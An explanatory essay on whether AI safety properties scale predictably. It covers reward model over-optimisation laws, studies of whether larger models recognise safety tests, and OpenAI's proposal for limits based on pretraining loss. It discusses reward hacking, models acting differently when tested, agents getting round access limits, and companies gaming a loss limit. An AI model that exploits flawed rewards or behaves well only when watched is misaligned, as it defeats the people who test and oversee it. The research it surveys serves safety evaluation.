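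Ganguli and colleagues also argue that, even without sudden jumps, developers may not learn what a language model can do until somebody tries, because people can give it any text they like. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. An ability that improves smoothly and is well understood can still cause harm if nobody has thought to test for it.

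This position has different consequences from the other two. Predictable loss makes large training runs a safer investment, which encourages companies to build larger models, but unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what those models will do. The paper warns that studies of harm in small models may not apply to larger ones. It also notes that harmful properties such as toxicity can grow along with useful abilities, so some harms may follow a trend, though researchers would need measurements to tell which ones do.

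### A scaling law for over-optimised rewards

The best-documented trend of this kind concerns learned rewards. To train a chatbot, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, too much training on its ratings makes the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

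Measuring the effect requires far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its ratings as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They optimised a language model's answers against each smaller model, and could then compare that model's ratings with the large model's.

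They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own parameters change. The true score R followed a different formula in each case:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The divergence is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. A score of zero means no improvement on the original answers. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the reward model.

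Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm:

| Method | d at the best true score | Best true score | d at which all the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

In the best-of-n formula, both constants change smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size and vary only β. Larger reward models gave better true scores, so with α fixed, β must fall as the reward model grows. Over-optimisation therefore sets in later and does less damage.

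A small change in β greatly changes the best true score and the KL divergence at which it occurs. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the score from 3.1 to 5.0 and the KL divergence from 106 to about 400. Forecasting how far a developer can safely optimise therefore requires an accurate estimate of β.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the true scores well. The extrapolation was smaller than these counts suggest, because the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d, its square root, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

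Surprisingly, the larger, more capable language model in this experiment was no better at exploiting a flawed reward. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the reward model's rating and the true score was also nearly the same.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data only after that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were close to chance and off the trend. So even this fairly orderly safety property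 has thresholds, and someone who studied only models below them would not have found the law.

In practice, developers can't see the true score, only the reward model's rating, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula. The law also comes from an experiment in which a neural network stood in for human judges, so it doesn't cover mistakes that people make when judging. An answer that fooled both the reward model and the people would count as a success.

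Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them accurately, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the true score. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in the true score more strongly than they support the exact equation. The formula also doesn't directly cover the training method behind o1, in which a program checks the answer, although a model may still find ways to pass a badly written check.

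### Whether larger models recognise tests more often

Safety tests are informative only if models behave the same way in tests as they do in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". If this ability grew predictably with model size, developers could work out in advance when to stop trusting a test.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported a power law of this kind in models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which use a direction in a network's internal activity to separate two kinds of input. They calculated this direction for each layer by subtracting the average activity on ordinary-use prompts from the average on test-like prompts, using a set of 203 entries. They then measured how well it sorted 400 other prompts using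 the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The evidence for a power law is weak. The abstract mentions 15 models, but the paper names only ten outside Alibaba's Qwen family, which Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis because of "anomalous awareness patterns". Evaluation awareness in the Qwen models did not increase with size as expected. The researchers suspected that these models had seen test material in training, but the evidence they cited came from other benchmarks. They also used the result from each model's best layer, which slightly favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from.

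In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. He found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

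| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family follows a power law. The probe results for Qwen go up and down, and both measures fall as Gemma grows. With 400 prompts, the sampling error in each AUROC is about 0.025, so the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is unlikely to be due to chance. The two measures also often disagree. Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked, and 40 per cent of its replies were unusable.

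The best layer for the probe also moved, from near the end of the network in most of the smaller models to near the beginning in the two largest Qwen models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly. A simpler explanation may fit the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, where the probe worked best on the input to the first of 48 layers, before the network had combined information from different tokens. A probe at that point can respond only to which words a prompt contains, so it may be detecting the typical vocabulary of tests, which probably shouldn't be called awareness.

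Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to classify 500 conversations as tests or ordinary use. Models with up to 2 billion parameters did little better than chance. The best model, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Ten times as many parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17, and the largest gain was about what making the model 270 times larger would produce.

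Much of this ability depended on format. When Nayan and colleagues used a set of prompts in which some test questions looked like casual chat and some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is hardly better than guessing. In a smaller comparison, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) concluded in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that small models rely on format while larger ones often reason about the context. None of their models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the claim needs testing on much larger ones.

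Whether models act on such cues matters more than whether they notice them. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, compared with 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Both introductions reduced compliance, which fits a general increase in caution better than a strategy of behaving well only under observation.

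Across these experiments, size predicts test recognition poorly, and the training after pretraining matters more. A new training recipe could therefore change how well models recognise tests even if their size and pretraining loss stay the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six of the open models it studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. But frontier models are probably much larger and have had far more reinforcement learning, so these results can't reliably predict how well they recognise tests. OpenAI has found the reasoning of its newest models harder to monitor than that of earlier ones.

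### What researchers would do differently

Someone who expects continuity should test a method on several sizes of model and look for a trend. Two sizes aren't enough, because the result can depend on which two are chosen. In Manek's results, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 to 0.754 between the Qwen models of 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, but fell by 0.10 between those of 3 billion and 7 billion. The models should also share a training recipe, because instruction tuning can have a larger effect than size.

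Continuity also makes forecasts possible. Before a company trains its next model, researchers could write down the score they expect a safety method to get on it and how large an error would mean that the trend had broken. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4's loss, and Gao and colleagues made one for over-optimisation. A wrong forecast would be useful even if the new model did better than expected, because it would show that researchers did not understand how the measured property changes. The forecasts should cover gradual quantities, such as the chance of catching misbehaviour, as well as the behaviour itself, which may stay perfect and then suddenly fail.

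If sudden changes are likely, a good trend on current models is weaker evidence about future ones, and it makes sense to prefer safety methods that would still work if training changed. A probe that reads one layer is fragile, since the best layer to probe can move from one end of the network to the other within a single model family. A monitor that reads chains of thought works only as long as models reason in words that people can follow. Limits on which files and passwords an agent can reach don't depend on how developers trained it, although a more capable agent may find a way around them. These limits also restrict useful work, and they don't make the model itself more trustworthy.

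If Ganguli and colleagues are right that nobody can list a model's abilities in advance, a fixed set of tests will miss some of them, however accurate the loss forecast is. Even when a new model is trained with a familiar method, developers would need to let many people explore it before release, release it in stages, and keep looking for unexpected uses afterwards.

Some precautions make sense on any of these views. Researchers can run each safety test with several introductions and report the difference, as Nayan and colleagues did. On harmless requests, the difference was close to zero, so the changes they found on harmful ones came from the wording. Researchers can also try to keep a model from recognising a test. Singh and Chaudhary removed telltale features from the prompt and adjusted the model's internal activity. Together, these changes altered the model's behaviour on about 71 per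 cent of 200 prompts that it had strongly associated with testing, but had no effect on the rest. Neither change worked as well alone. Adjusting a model's internal activity also makes it slightly different from the model the public would use.

### Limits tied to pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki accepts much of the argument for unpredictability, but bases a practical proposal on what can be predicted. In OpenAI's post on perplexity, he predicts that alignment auditing will get worse as loss falls, and that models will become more aware of both testing and training. He thinks AI will help with alignment research too, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining as much as AI might allow.

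He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He also wants shared standards for evaluating models and for having critics attack the safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, before anyone uses the model.

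Developers can often forecast a model's loss before a large training run, so with a limit based on loss, they could stop before creating a model that crosses it. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished or partly trained model. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, gives a reason to prefer a limit on loss to one on compute. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and under a fixed compute limit, models could keep improving as methods improved.

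Reactions were mostly favourable. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on, and urged other companies to publish their figures. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He linked it to the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September, in which they agreed to set safety standards. Suleyman promised that Microsoft would keep sharing its pretraining progress, and called coordination one of the hardest parts of AI safety.

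The main technical objection is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed, so a company could stay within a limit on loss and still build much more capable systems. Pachocki lists this weakness, and it is presumably one reason he mentions other measurements, but he does not specify what they would be.

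Goodhart's law also applies to the limit. Today a company has an incentive to lower its loss, which keeps the measure fairly reliable. Under a limit, a company close to the threshold would benefit from reporting a higher loss. It could remove training text that resembles the test, which would raise the loss on that test without making the model much less capable in general. Reporting bits per byte would prevent manipulation through the tokenizer, but not through the training text. An outside body would have to choose the test text, keep it secret and probably replace it from time to time.

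Companies may not agree to a limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would accept one. Anthropic has said it prefers to rely on capability tests, but thezvi complains that it has not named a specific alternative. He adds that securities law may prevent the company from publishing loss figures until the quiet period after its stock market flotation ends on 14 December. Amodei has called for companies to "pace the frontier", but according to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that this call does not describe the company's own plans for developing or releasing models.

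OpenAI's Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date either, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit would have to be above that range to take effect before they appear. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, which leaves little time for a long negotiation.
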